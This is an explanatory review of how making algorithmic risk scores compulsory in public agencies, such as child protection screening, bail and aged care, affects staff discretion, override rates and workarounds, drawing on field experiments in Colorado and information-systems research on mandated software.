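# How compulsory AI use changes frontline discretion and the willingness to override

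## What it means to make an AI tool compulsory, and what counts as an override

Public agencies in many countries give their staff software that scores a case or proposes a decision. A child protection worker may see an estimate of the chance that a judge will later remove a child from home, and a judge setting bail may see an estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Such a number or category is a risk score. When a policy attaches an action to the score, such as "release without money bail", that action is the tool's recommendation. Some agencies let staff choose whether to use the tool, while others make it compulsory by requiring staff to run, view, consider or follow it.

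"AI" is a loose term for these tools. Some are statistical models fitted to past records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania built its child welfare score from nearly 77,000 earlier referrals, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Others are fixed rules written by people. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool that sorts older Australians into funding levels as a rules-based algorithm.

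### Discretion at the front line

A compulsory tool affects frontline discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide individual cases by their own judgement. The standard account is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, including teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Their combined decisions become the agency's policy, regardless of what the legislature wrote.

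More rules do not necessarily shrink this discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's time were so long, and changed so often, that clerks could only apply them selectively. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartial treatment. Lipsky adds that discretion persists partly because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them.

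Lipsky also recorded what staff did when managers tried to take discretion away, long before staff had risk scores. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a rule that staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. An applicant who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked the rule, and the plan did not work. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, other people's files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies.

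Doctors in the hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the federal agency that treated former soldiers, found a similar gap. They could treat outpatients only in preparation for a hospital admission, yet few of the patients on the pre-admission list ever entered hospital. When the agency began to allow outpatient care openly, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been using the list as a pretext for treating outpatients. Nobody in either case had to refuse the rule openly, but the doctors' evasion got patients treated, whereas the one in Boston protected a mostly white clientele.

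Lipsky thought that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to machines. Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described Dutch agencies that had largely done so. Officials who awarded student grants had once judged each applicant personally. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university. In the 1960s the office began using computers, first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for the decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer had decided. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected.

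Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a shift from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. They argue that discretion moves to the designers, who settle what a vague legal term means when they turn it into code. An administrative court rejected one such choice, about students' travel expenses. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, a 2026 paper that builds on this argument, points out that a caseworker can soften a rule for one person, but an agency can soften a rule in code only by redesigning the system.

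The argument is explicitly limited to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed law, where the statute already has an if/then form. It leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Child protection and bail also fit the model badly, because the official has to judge what may happen to a particular person. In such work, agencies have mostly kept the official and added the tool, so the exact terms of the rule matter.

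### Five degrees of compulsion

People use the word "compulsory" for quite different rules. From the loosest to the strictest, an agency's arrangement can take five forms:

1. Staff may consult the tool. A child protection team can open a family's risk score or leave it unopened.
2. The agency always shows the score. Call screeners in Allegheny County see a score or a risk label on every general neglect report.
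3. The law requires officials to consider the score. Kentucky made its bail judges do this before deciding on a defendant's release.
4. The recommendation is the default, meaning the decision that stands unless an official acts to change it, and a departure needs a reason. A judge who wants money bail for a low-risk defendant has to write down why.
5. Staff cannot change the result. Australian aged care assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decision, according to the national Ombudsman's findings in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

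Showing everyone the score removes the choice not to look. Requiring staff to consider it is formally stricter, although an outsider can hardly tell whether a judge weighed the score or merely had it available. Making the tool's result the default adds effort to disagreeing, because staff must act to change the result but can accept it by doing nothing. If staff can't change the result, they can influence only the inputs.

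*Judging Risk*, a law review article on how American judges use risk assessment, divides use more coarsely into advisory, presumptive and mandatory, and reports that states have chosen advisory use. "Advisory" could describe both a score that a judge can leave unopened and one that a statute orders the judge to consider. Whether judges behave differently under those two rules is much of what needs explaining.

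One tool can also be compulsory to different degrees. Allegheny's software shows a number when a score is in the middle of the scale but sets a default when it is at the extremes. Practice may also differ from the written rule. Dutch grant officers were free to reject the computer's proposal but mostly accepted it.

### Overrides, workarounds and what the rate leaves out

An override is a recorded decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or default. If the tool gives only a score, such as 11 out of 20, with no recommendation, a screener who investigates the report has not overridden anything. The override rate is therefore the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) similarly counts agreement only among referrals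 that the tool had flagged for investigation.

A workaround gets an official the result they want without a recorded override. The official may ignore the tool or change the answers entered into it. For example, an assessor who expects the tool to award an older person too little help might change the answer about managing stairs from "with difficulty" to "not at all". The tool may then award the level of help the assessor had in mind, and the file will show that the assessor agreed with it. But changed answers do not prove a workaround. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that its screeners reran their tool with slightly different data to find out how it calculated the score.

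A low override rate is hard to interpret. If staff override 2% of recommendations, the tool may be accurate, staff may accept whatever it recommends, or they may have adjusted the inputs first, leaving nothing to override. To find out which, an agency has to examine case outcomes and the history of edits to the form.

The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the tool. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can use only a limited number of overrides over a fixed period. The caseworker should use one only when the gain now is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. For instance, with two decisions and one override left, today's gain must at least match the average gain expected tomorrow. When more places are free, a smaller gain is enough to justify an override.

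Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit that idea. When people left a housing programme and freed places, caseworkers used more of their overrides to assign people to it. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which staffing and intake schedules could explain equally well. The researchers reconstructed the study's "default" from past assignments, so the evidence concerns deviations from usual practice more than open disagreement with a tool.

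### Two offices with the same override rate

Even a rate that records every disagreement doesn't show whether the disagreements were right. Suppose two offices use a tool that decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If each office overrides 100 results, both have an override rate of 10%, regardless of how many of the tool's errors they corrected.

In the first office, 80 of the 100 overrides correct the tool's errors, leaving 20 errors in place. The other 20 overrides turn correct results into wrong ones, so the office ends with 40 wrong decisions, well below the 100 it would have had without overrides. In the second office, only 10 overrides correct errors. The other 90 make correct results wrong, and 90 of the tool's errors remain, so the office ends with 180 wrong decisions, more than if it had never overridden the tool. Its staff picked out errors no better than chance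 would, since one in ten of the tool's results is wrong and 100 chosen at random would contain about ten errors.

In general, if the tool makes E errors and staff make V overrides, of which h correct an error, the number of wrong decisions afterwards is E + V − 2h. Overrides reduce the total only when more than half of them correct an error. This is a demanding standard when the tool is right nine times in ten, because staff have to find the cases where it is more likely wrong than right.

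The arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, though an agency may have good reason to weigh them differently. A child protection office might accept several needless investigations to avoid leaving one child in danger. The arithmetic also requires knowing which results were wrong, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Because the full calculation is rarely possible, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sensibly recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons given, the time spent on review and a qualitative look at individual cases.

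### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) divides it into following incorrect advice and failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

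*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare screening, describes two opposing phenomena, one that leads people to comply too much with a tool and one that leads them to comply too little. The two can't both occur in a single decision, but an office can suffer from both across many decisions. The second office in the example may have, since it accepted 90 errors and rejected 90 correct results. Its override rate alone would not show either problem.

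*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants, so accepting one wrong result from a very accurate tool is not enough to establish it. Experiments often use a simpler test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the American public with West Point cadets, coded any acceptance of incorrect advice as automation bias and any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. Aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 45.1% against 9.0% among the public and 44.4% against 3.9% among the cadets.

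Snow found a milder pattern in interviews with 13 children's services practitioners in the United States and Britain. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, and few simply deferred to it. The sample is tiny, and staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in daily work, so their answers were hypothetical. Still, both studies are evidence against assuming that people automatically obey a machine. But they provide little evidence about workers whose employer requires the tool and records each departure from it.

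### Why comparing agencies is not enough

Staff who must use an AI tool might defer to it more, override it openly, or appear to comply while working around it. Staff under the same rule might respond in different ways.

Comparing override rates between agencies with stricter and looser rules does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the tools, the stakes and the staff also differ. Allegheny's model estimates the risk that a child will have to leave home, and call screeners use it to decide whether to investigate. Australia's algorithm turns a clinical assessment into a level of funding. If staff in one place depart from the tool more often, the reason may be the rule, the tool's accuracy or the fear of a child's death. Agencies also choose their rules, and one that trusts its tool or distrusts its staff is presumably quicker to make use compulsory.

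Comparing one agency before and after the rule changed removes some of these differences, provided that the tool and the staff stayed much the same. If staff cannot change the result, the override rate is necessarily zero, and researchers must look for any resistance in the inputs, complaints and appeals.

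## What research on compulsory workplace software predicts

Employers required staff to use particular software long before they bought risk scores. Since the 1980s, information systems researchers have studied how people respond to such requirements, mostly in banks, hospitals and accounting offices. The programs they studied seldom made judgements about people, so applying the findings to caseworkers or judges calls for some care.

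### The technology acceptance model

Much of this work starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in a 1986 doctoral thesis. Ahmad and Basden describe its parts in *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model*. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take no physical or mental effort. These two beliefs shape the person's attitude to using the system, which shapes their intention to use it, and that intention leads to actual use. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness. Other factors, such as the system's features, affect use only through these two beliefs.

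Davis took the model from a general theory of behaviour that also included the subjective norm, a person's belief about whether the people who matter to them think they should do something. Davis dropped the norm because the model was meant for new systems, and users would not yet have heard their superiors' or colleagues' views on these systems.

In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) followed 107 students who were new to a word processor. The intentions the students stated after a one-hour introduction correlated at 0.35 with their use of the program 14 weeks later. Early intentions therefore accounted for only about an eighth of the differences in use, even though the students were free to act on them.

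### When the employer requires the software

Hartwick and Barki (1994) reintroduced the subjective norm, meaning other people's expectations, and tested whether its importance changed when use was compulsory. Kaasbøll (2005), in *Explaining the role of user participation in information system use*, summarises their survey of Canadians whose organisations were developing new systems. Of 1,059 prospective users, 293 gave usable answers before development, and 105 of those answered again once the system was running. They compared 62 people who had to use their system with 58 who could choose. Where use was compulsory, other people's expectations mattered, and having helped to develop the system made no detectable difference to use. Among the voluntary users, those who had taken responsibility in the project used the system more. A modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small,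 so the study is only weak evidence that consulting staff about a compulsory tool is pointless.

In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) examined change over time by following 156 people in four organisations, two with voluntary systems and two with compulsory ones. They questioned people before the system arrived and again one and three months afterwards. According to Ahmad and Basden, social pressure directly raised the intention to use a system only where use was compulsory. The effect weakened as people gained experience.

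*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003), a larger study with usage logs, found much the same. It followed 215 employees of four organisations for six months. For 119 of them, the software was optional and was either an online meeting tool or a database of industry standards. The other 96 had to use theirs. Of these, 58 were bank analysts who evaluated accounts with a portfolio analyser, and 38 were accountants in public administration who kept the books in a set program. On a seven-point scale of voluntariness, the optional users rated their use at about 6.5 and the compulsory users at about 1.5.

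In the compulsory group, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived pressure was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in intention to use the software, both just after training and a month later. By three months the figure was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. After controlling for usefulness and ease of use, the effect had already disappeared by one month. Pressure had no detectable effect in the voluntary group at any point. The effect of usefulness grew from 0.42 to 0.60 in the compulsory group.

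Venkatesh and colleagues explain the early effect as compliance. Staff go along with people who can reward or punish them, particularly while they know too little about a system to have a firm opinion of it. Once they have worked with it, they judge it by what it does for their job. On this evidence, managers can get staff to use a tool by insisting on it, but their insistence won't keep staff convinced of its value for long.

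*Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) reported a different result in banking. Staff received training on a new system, and then the old one stopped running. According to Ahmad and Basden, ease of use predicted staff's intention to use the system better than usefulness did. People who found the system useful liked it more, but liking it had no significant effect on whether they intended to use it. Ahmad and Basden also describe a study in a bank's treasury department, which found that ease of use mattered more than usefulness for staff satisfaction. Perhaps people with no alternative care most about how easy a program is to use. But the systems differed as well as the rules, and the conflict with Venkatesh and colleagues remains unresolved.

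Some of the confusion comes from the word "voluntary". *Voluntary Use of Information Technology* (2017), a review of this literature, found inconsistent results and distinguished perceived, intended and realizable voluntariness. Managers may intend a tool to be optional while staff believe it is required, or while the workload leaves no time to work without it.

### Why usage stops measuring acceptance

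A bank analyst who has to open the portfolio analyser can still decide how long to work with it. In the logs that Venkatesh and colleagues collected, intention predicted the time people spent in the system almost equally well whether use was compulsory or voluntary, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.61. Ahmad and Basden's argument is therefore a little too strong when it holds that compulsory usage is always 100% and so can't be used to judge a system's quality.

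Time spent in the system is a poor guide to acceptance, because a long session may mean that an analyst finds the program valuable or that it is hard to operate. Rawstorne and colleagues (2000), whose work Ahmad and Basden review, found a related problem among nurses who had to use a computerised patient record. They measured three behaviours separately: updating care plans as a patient's condition changed, using the plans to organise care, and using them to teach students. The technology acceptance model predicted the second and third but not the first. Nurses saved up their changes and entered them at the end of the day or week. A count of completed updates would have shown full compliance, although a colleague who opened the plan at noon might have read yesterday's version.

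Other researchers measure satisfaction. In *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology*, Chan, Thong and colleagues measured it among 1,179 Hong Kong citizens before and after the government issued them a compulsory smart card. Satisfaction is evidence of morale, but a caseworker can follow a risk score she dislikes or ignore one she likes. Unlike a ledger program, a tool that produces a score or recommendation offers a judgment that workers can consult without accepting. Researchers can tell whether workers accepted it only by examining their decisions.

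### Workarounds and what triggers them

The nurses' delayed updates are workarounds in Steven Alter's broad sense. *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) defines a workaround as a change people make to how they work to get past an obstacle to a goal. The obstacle can be a software fault, an unusual case or a management rule, and the goal can be the organisation's or the worker's own. Alter treats the choice to use a workaround as roughly rational, with workers weighing the likely benefit against the effort and risk.

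Ferneley and Sobreperez (2006), drawing on two case studies, sort workarounds into three kinds. "Hindrance" workarounds avoid a procedure that people find slow or difficult, "harmless" ones make no real difference to the work or the data, and "essential" ones are the only way to finish the task. The same act can be any of the three. A caseworker who enters a rough guess in a compulsory field may be saving time (hindrance), filling in a box that no one reads (harmless), or dealing with a client whose situation fits none of the options (essential). An agency that punishes all three kinds will punish some staff for doing necessary work.

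Boudreau and Robey (2005) watched workarounds develop in a large government agency that had installed an integrated administrative system. Employees at first avoided the system as far as they could. Later, after learning from one another how it behaved, they got round its limits by using it in ways its designers had not intended. Pressure from superiors has its greatest effect in the first weeks, before staff know enough to work around the software skilfully, so an evaluation of a new tool that stops after a few months may record the period when staff are most compliant.

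Burdensome rules can also weaken people's sense that breaking them is wrong. In *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss surveyed 539 employees about security policies at work. Those who found the requirements heavy, complex and uncertain were more inclined to excuse violations to themselves, and employees who did so were more likely to break the rules deliberately. The study covered only security rules, and a survey cannot establish causation, but a caseworker who has to complete a long form for a score they distrust is in a similar position.

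### Reactance

A different explanation for resistance is that people dislike compulsion itself. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, people try to recover a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away, and the forbidden choice becomes more attractive to them. The theory implies that a judge might reject a recommendation that they would have accepted as optional advice.

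Studies of workplace systems offer little support for reactance. In *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology*, stockbrokers came to view a compulsory trading-industry system more negatively over time. Ahmad and Basden describe a bank treasury department where complaints and staff turnover followed within months of a new compulsory system. Reactance may not explain either result, because people also come to resent software that works badly. Venkatesh and colleagues found that, under compulsion, people who felt more pressure to use the system had stronger intentions to use it, whereas reactance would predict weaker ones. But intending to open a program is a mild form of compliance, and reactance might appear only when the tool affects a decision that staff regard as theirs.

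To tell whether workers dislike a tool or dislike being required to use it, an employer would have to require it in some teams and leave it optional in others. Such clean comparisons are hard to find for employers' AI mandates. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) had a clear design, but it compared child protection sessions with and without access to a risk score, so it cannot isolate the effect of requiring workers to use one.

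### A limited supply of overrides

Staff who are free to override may still hold back because each override makes the next one harder. Superiors notice when staff override often, and a caseworker cannot place a family in housing that is full. Pokharel and colleagues model an override budget that can cover any number of decisions.

Let V(τ, k) be the best total result the worker can expect with τ decisions and k overrides left. Just before a decision, the worker should override if the gain over the default is at least

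V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the saved override would add to the decisions still to come. This threshold falls as the end of the period approaches, and it is zero when the worker has an override for every remaining decision.

Suppose a worker faces two decisions but can override only one, and the gain from overriding is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the worker still has the override at the second decision, they will use it for any gain, which averages 0.5. They should therefore override the first decision only if the gain exceeds 0.5. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 0.75. The other half of the time, the worker saves the override for the second decision, where it is worth 0.5 on average. The expected total is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a worker who always overrides the first decision.

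If there were three decisions, the first threshold would be 0.625, because that would be the value of waiting. A worker who saw a gain of 0.6 would accept the recommendation despite believing it was wrong, and this would look like agreement in the agency's records.

If the tool's default is already the best choice in half of all cases, the average gain at the second decision drops to 0.25, and so does the first threshold. A more accurate tool should therefore make staff more willing to override when they disagree with it, because they are less likely to meet a stronger case later.

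Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount leaves the override rate unchanged. With gains between 0 and 100, the threshold in the two-decision example would be 50, and half of first cases would still pass it. The override rate depends instead on how the gains are distributed. The worker should save overrides for rare cases if most gains are small and a few are enormous, as when an override averts an immediate danger, but has little reason to wait if all gains are of similar size. The proof assumes that workers can see the size of each gain. In practice, staff have to guess, and one who guesses badly can ration overrides carefully and still use them on the wrong cases.

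The homelessness records from St. Louis cover 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed people by professional judgement. To reconstruct the default placement, the researchers fitted a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household. The tree predicted either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer. When exits from transitional housing over the previous week were one standard deviation higher (4.4 more people), caseworkers had 19% lower odds of refusing transitional housing to a household the tree had assigned to it. They had 10% higher odds of moving a household up from shelter to transitional housing, but this result did not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

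The researchers acknowledge that caseworkers who respond only to scarcity, with no budget in mind, would behave the same way when places open up. The data also fit the model imperfectly, because in the theory every override uses up some of the budget, whereas a St. Louis caseworker who chose shelter against the tree's prediction was saving a scarce place.

### Predictions for public agencies

If the research on acceptance applies here, a new requirement to view or consider a score should change decisions most in the first months, while staff are paying attention to what their superiors want. After that, their agreement with the score should depend on whether they find it useful. A lasting change among staff who think the tool is worthless would be evidence against this explanation.

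A rule that makes it harder to disagree with the tool, for instance by requiring a written reason, should reduce the number of overrides. If staff are choosing which overrides are worth the effort, they will drop the least valuable ones first, and the overrides that remain should correct errors more often than before. There is no reason to expect this improvement if staff have just stopped checking the tool. Overrides should also become more common when more resources are available to act on them, such as free housing places or investigators with time to spare.

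Workarounds should be most common where staff believe a result is wrong and overriding it openly is difficult or impossible. They should increase as staff learn how the software turns answers into results. An agency could check its records for answers changed after someone saw a first result, or for an unusual number of scores just past a cut-off.

Reactance would instead lead experienced officials who remember deciding freely to reject even accurate recommendations more often than new recruits do, and rejections would rise as soon as the rule took effect. Officials who object only to a poor tool would reject its recommendations mainly in the kinds of case where they have seen it fail.

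## Child protection teams who may consult a risk score or ignore it

In parts of Colorado, child protection teams can look up a risk score for each reported child and then decide as they think best. They do not have to justify disagreeing with the score, so they do not need to work around it. Their behaviour is a baseline for judging what changes when an agency makes a tool compulsory.

Two studies of risk scores in Colorado cover different counties with closely related tools. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a field experiment in a large, unnamed county that randomised which families' scores the teams could see. The other study used transcripts of what caseworkers in Douglas County said about the scores in their meetings. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built both tools, and both predict the same event on the same scale. But *Better Together?* lists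 Douglas County as an earlier user of a similar tool, and the Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) mentions that Douglas had its own randomised trial.

### The team decision and the score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in the experiment's county, a hotline worker writes down the allegation and a team usually discusses it the next weekday morning. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor. They look up the family's history with the agency and any criminal records, then talk until they all agree on whether to send an investigator. They screen in about 30% of reports, and many of the families they screen out never learn that anyone reported them.

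The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. It comes from a statistical model fitted to about 500,000 past records. The predicted chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Given one child who later enters foster care and another who does not, the model gives the first a higher predicted risk about 76% of the time.

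The model relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. Whether the law calls for an investigation, however, depends heavily on that allegation. A team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record. It should not investigate a family with a long record if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The tool attaches no recommendation to the score, so strictly speaking the teams have nothing to override.

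### How often teams looked

The experiment ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The screen showed no score for families in the control group.

Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it, and nobody faced consequences for not opening it. Teams still recorded the score in 73% of the cases where they had access. They probably consulted it in more, because some teams may have looked without making a note. In another 11% of cases, someone tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. That leaves at most about one case in six with no record of anyone trying. Staff may have felt less free to ignore the score than the rule allowed, since their supervisor was usually the person who opened the tool.

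### What happened to investigations and children

Access to the score did not change the total number of investigations. At each score, including high ones, a child's chance of being investigated was much the same with or without the tool.

Children whose teams had access to the tool nevertheless seem to have fared better. Grimon and Mills tracked children in statewide hospital records from 30 days after the report. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the group with access, at about 0.13 per child against 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of that index was 60% lower, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

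These results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the six kinds of visit fell significantly at the 5% level on its own, and the researchers had not specified in advance what formula they would use to combine them. They detected no change in repeat reports or removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to reveal even a fairly large change in removals.

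The estimates have also changed. A 2024 abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme, under *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, reported a 32% fall in injury hospitalisations. It also reported that teams with the tool investigated high-scoring children less often. Grimon and Mills traced the difference in investigations to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and the difference disappeared when they excluded those children. Children whose teams tried to see a score but could not did no better than the control group, which supports the idea that seeing the score was what helped. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

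### How a score can help teams that do not follow it

If teams investigated no more children, and no more of those with high scores, they must have chosen different children at each level of risk. Grimon and Mills tested this on children whose reports the teams had screened out. These children later came to less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, if the team had access to the score. No investigator had visited either group as a result of those reports, so the most likely reason is that teams with the tool were better at recognising which children they could safely leave. Among children who were screened in, investigators found existing injuries in about 11% when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not.

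An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten reported children all have a score of 18, and the team has time to investigate three. Without the tool, members spend most of the meeting piecing together old files and choose the three children with the longest records, one of whom is in danger now. With the tool, they take the history as given, ask what has changed at home, and choose three children, two of whom are in danger now. In both cases the team investigates 30% of the children with a score of 18, so anyone comparing decisions with scores would conclude that the tool had no effect.

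The researchers similarly think the score spared workers some of the effort of assembling a family's history and directed their attention to information the model lacked. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements in the discussion notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

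A high score also doesn't measure how much another visit would help. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and one more might have added little. Small shifts in vocabulary are weak evidence of how people reasoned, though, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number might have reminded teams to think about family history.

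Teams did respond to low scores for Black children. Without the tool, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but with the tool the two rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings, which covered 207 reports. The transcripts can show what teams did with a score after seeing it, which hospital records cannot. The county randomly assigned access to the score, so only some of these teams had it. Those teams had less freedom than the teams in the experiment, because their instructions were to discuss the report, reach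 an initial view, and then open the score and take it into account, although they still made the final decision.

Workers found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". A team has to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 gives it little reason to do either. The screen also displayed the predicted removal rate, which could have helped teams agree on a cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

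Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, mainly as confirmation of their own view. When a score matched the team's view, workers said so and went on to the next report, and the researchers saw nobody question it. When it did not match, workers looked for what was wrong with the tool. Some made a game of guessing the score beforehand. One guessed 8, learned that it was 15, and after a brief exchange about the family's history decided to "stick with 8".

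The most common complaints were that the tool relied too heavily on old records, gave too much weight to facts such as a parent's drinking, and had no information about the family's current situation. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In four other cases, workers pointed out that the family was already seeing a social worker or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

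Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new report. Others were based on guesses. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model contained no such data, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. The transcripts do not cover what happened to the children afterwards, so they cannot show whether workers were correcting the tool's errors or dismissing useful warnings.

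Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and both changes led to more scrutiny of a family. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, one worker was uneasy enough to alert the colleagues handling that report and propose a single investigation.

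A statistical test found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but it could have missed a large effect. The result is compatible with the odds of an investigation rising by about 6%, or falling by about 9%, for each extra point on the scale, which would add up to a large difference between scores of 5 and 15. Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations in another county, even though the tool there seems to have changed which children the teams chose. The transcripts are better evidence that teams in Douglas County seldom changed their minds.

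The researchers did not find principled resistance either, such as workers refusing to open the tool or treating it as a threat to their professional authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke opposition, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay in the job long, have a weaker institutional position than judges. A simpler explanation is that workers had little to resist, because a team could follow its instructions by looking at the score and keeping its decision.

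### Seeing the score before or after deciding

The order of the meeting may explain part of the contrast between the counties. In the experiment, someone read the allegation aloud and opened the score, and then the team deliberated. In Douglas County, the team formed a view before seeing the score. People who have already agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it, whereas people who are still deciding can use the score to prompt questions.

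Workers in Douglas County also discussed whether a concern was old or new, which teams in the experiment did more often when they had the score. But the Douglas County workers often did so after they had made up their minds, to explain why the score was wrong. Asking workers for an initial view before showing them the score may therefore protect independent judgement but make the tool less useful. This is a conjecture, because neither study varied the order and the counties differed in other ways, but it would be easy to test.

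Staff who are free to ignore a risk score sometimes still act in line with it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a high score may have suited that task better than it suits deciding whether to investigate a new allegation.

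### A third county, where the effect faded

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large county in the western United States with the same kind of score. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool used in the Colorado experiment. The county introduced its score in December 2021 and encouraged supervisors leading team meetings to consult it. Because of a technical fault, they could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones.

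Access to the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, and when teams did screen in low-risk families, they assigned more of them to a less intrusive form of assessment. The effects were strongest in the early months and then weakened, even though teams opened the tool more often. Staff might have learned from it, or they might have kept looking at it without giving it much thought. The design is weaker than a randomised trial because the researchers lacked reliable records from before the tool was introduced of which meetings took place in the morning.

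Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies, because an optional tool may have little effect but a stronger effect may require a rule. They suggest that teams could investigate every high-risk report by default, unless they record a reason not to. Allegheny County already has such a default for its highest scores.

### What optional use leaves open

Grimon and Mills estimated whether requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20 would have helped in their county. They looked at children with that score whom the teams had screened out. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. The requirement might therefore have prevented considerable harm compared with having no tool, but much less compared with letting teams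 use the score as they chose. The difference between the two groups is uncertain (p = 0.070).

The researchers also simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest predicted risk, with no human judgement. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did not clearly outperform teams with optional access to the risk score. It would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated.

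Both exercises replace some or all of the teams' existing decisions on paper, so they cannot predict how workers would behave under a real requirement. A team that must investigate every child with a score of 20 might stop discussing those children carefully, or might start treating a 19 as safe. If the number of investigators stayed the same, every compulsory visit would take time from another family, perhaps one with a low score but a new, unexplained injury.

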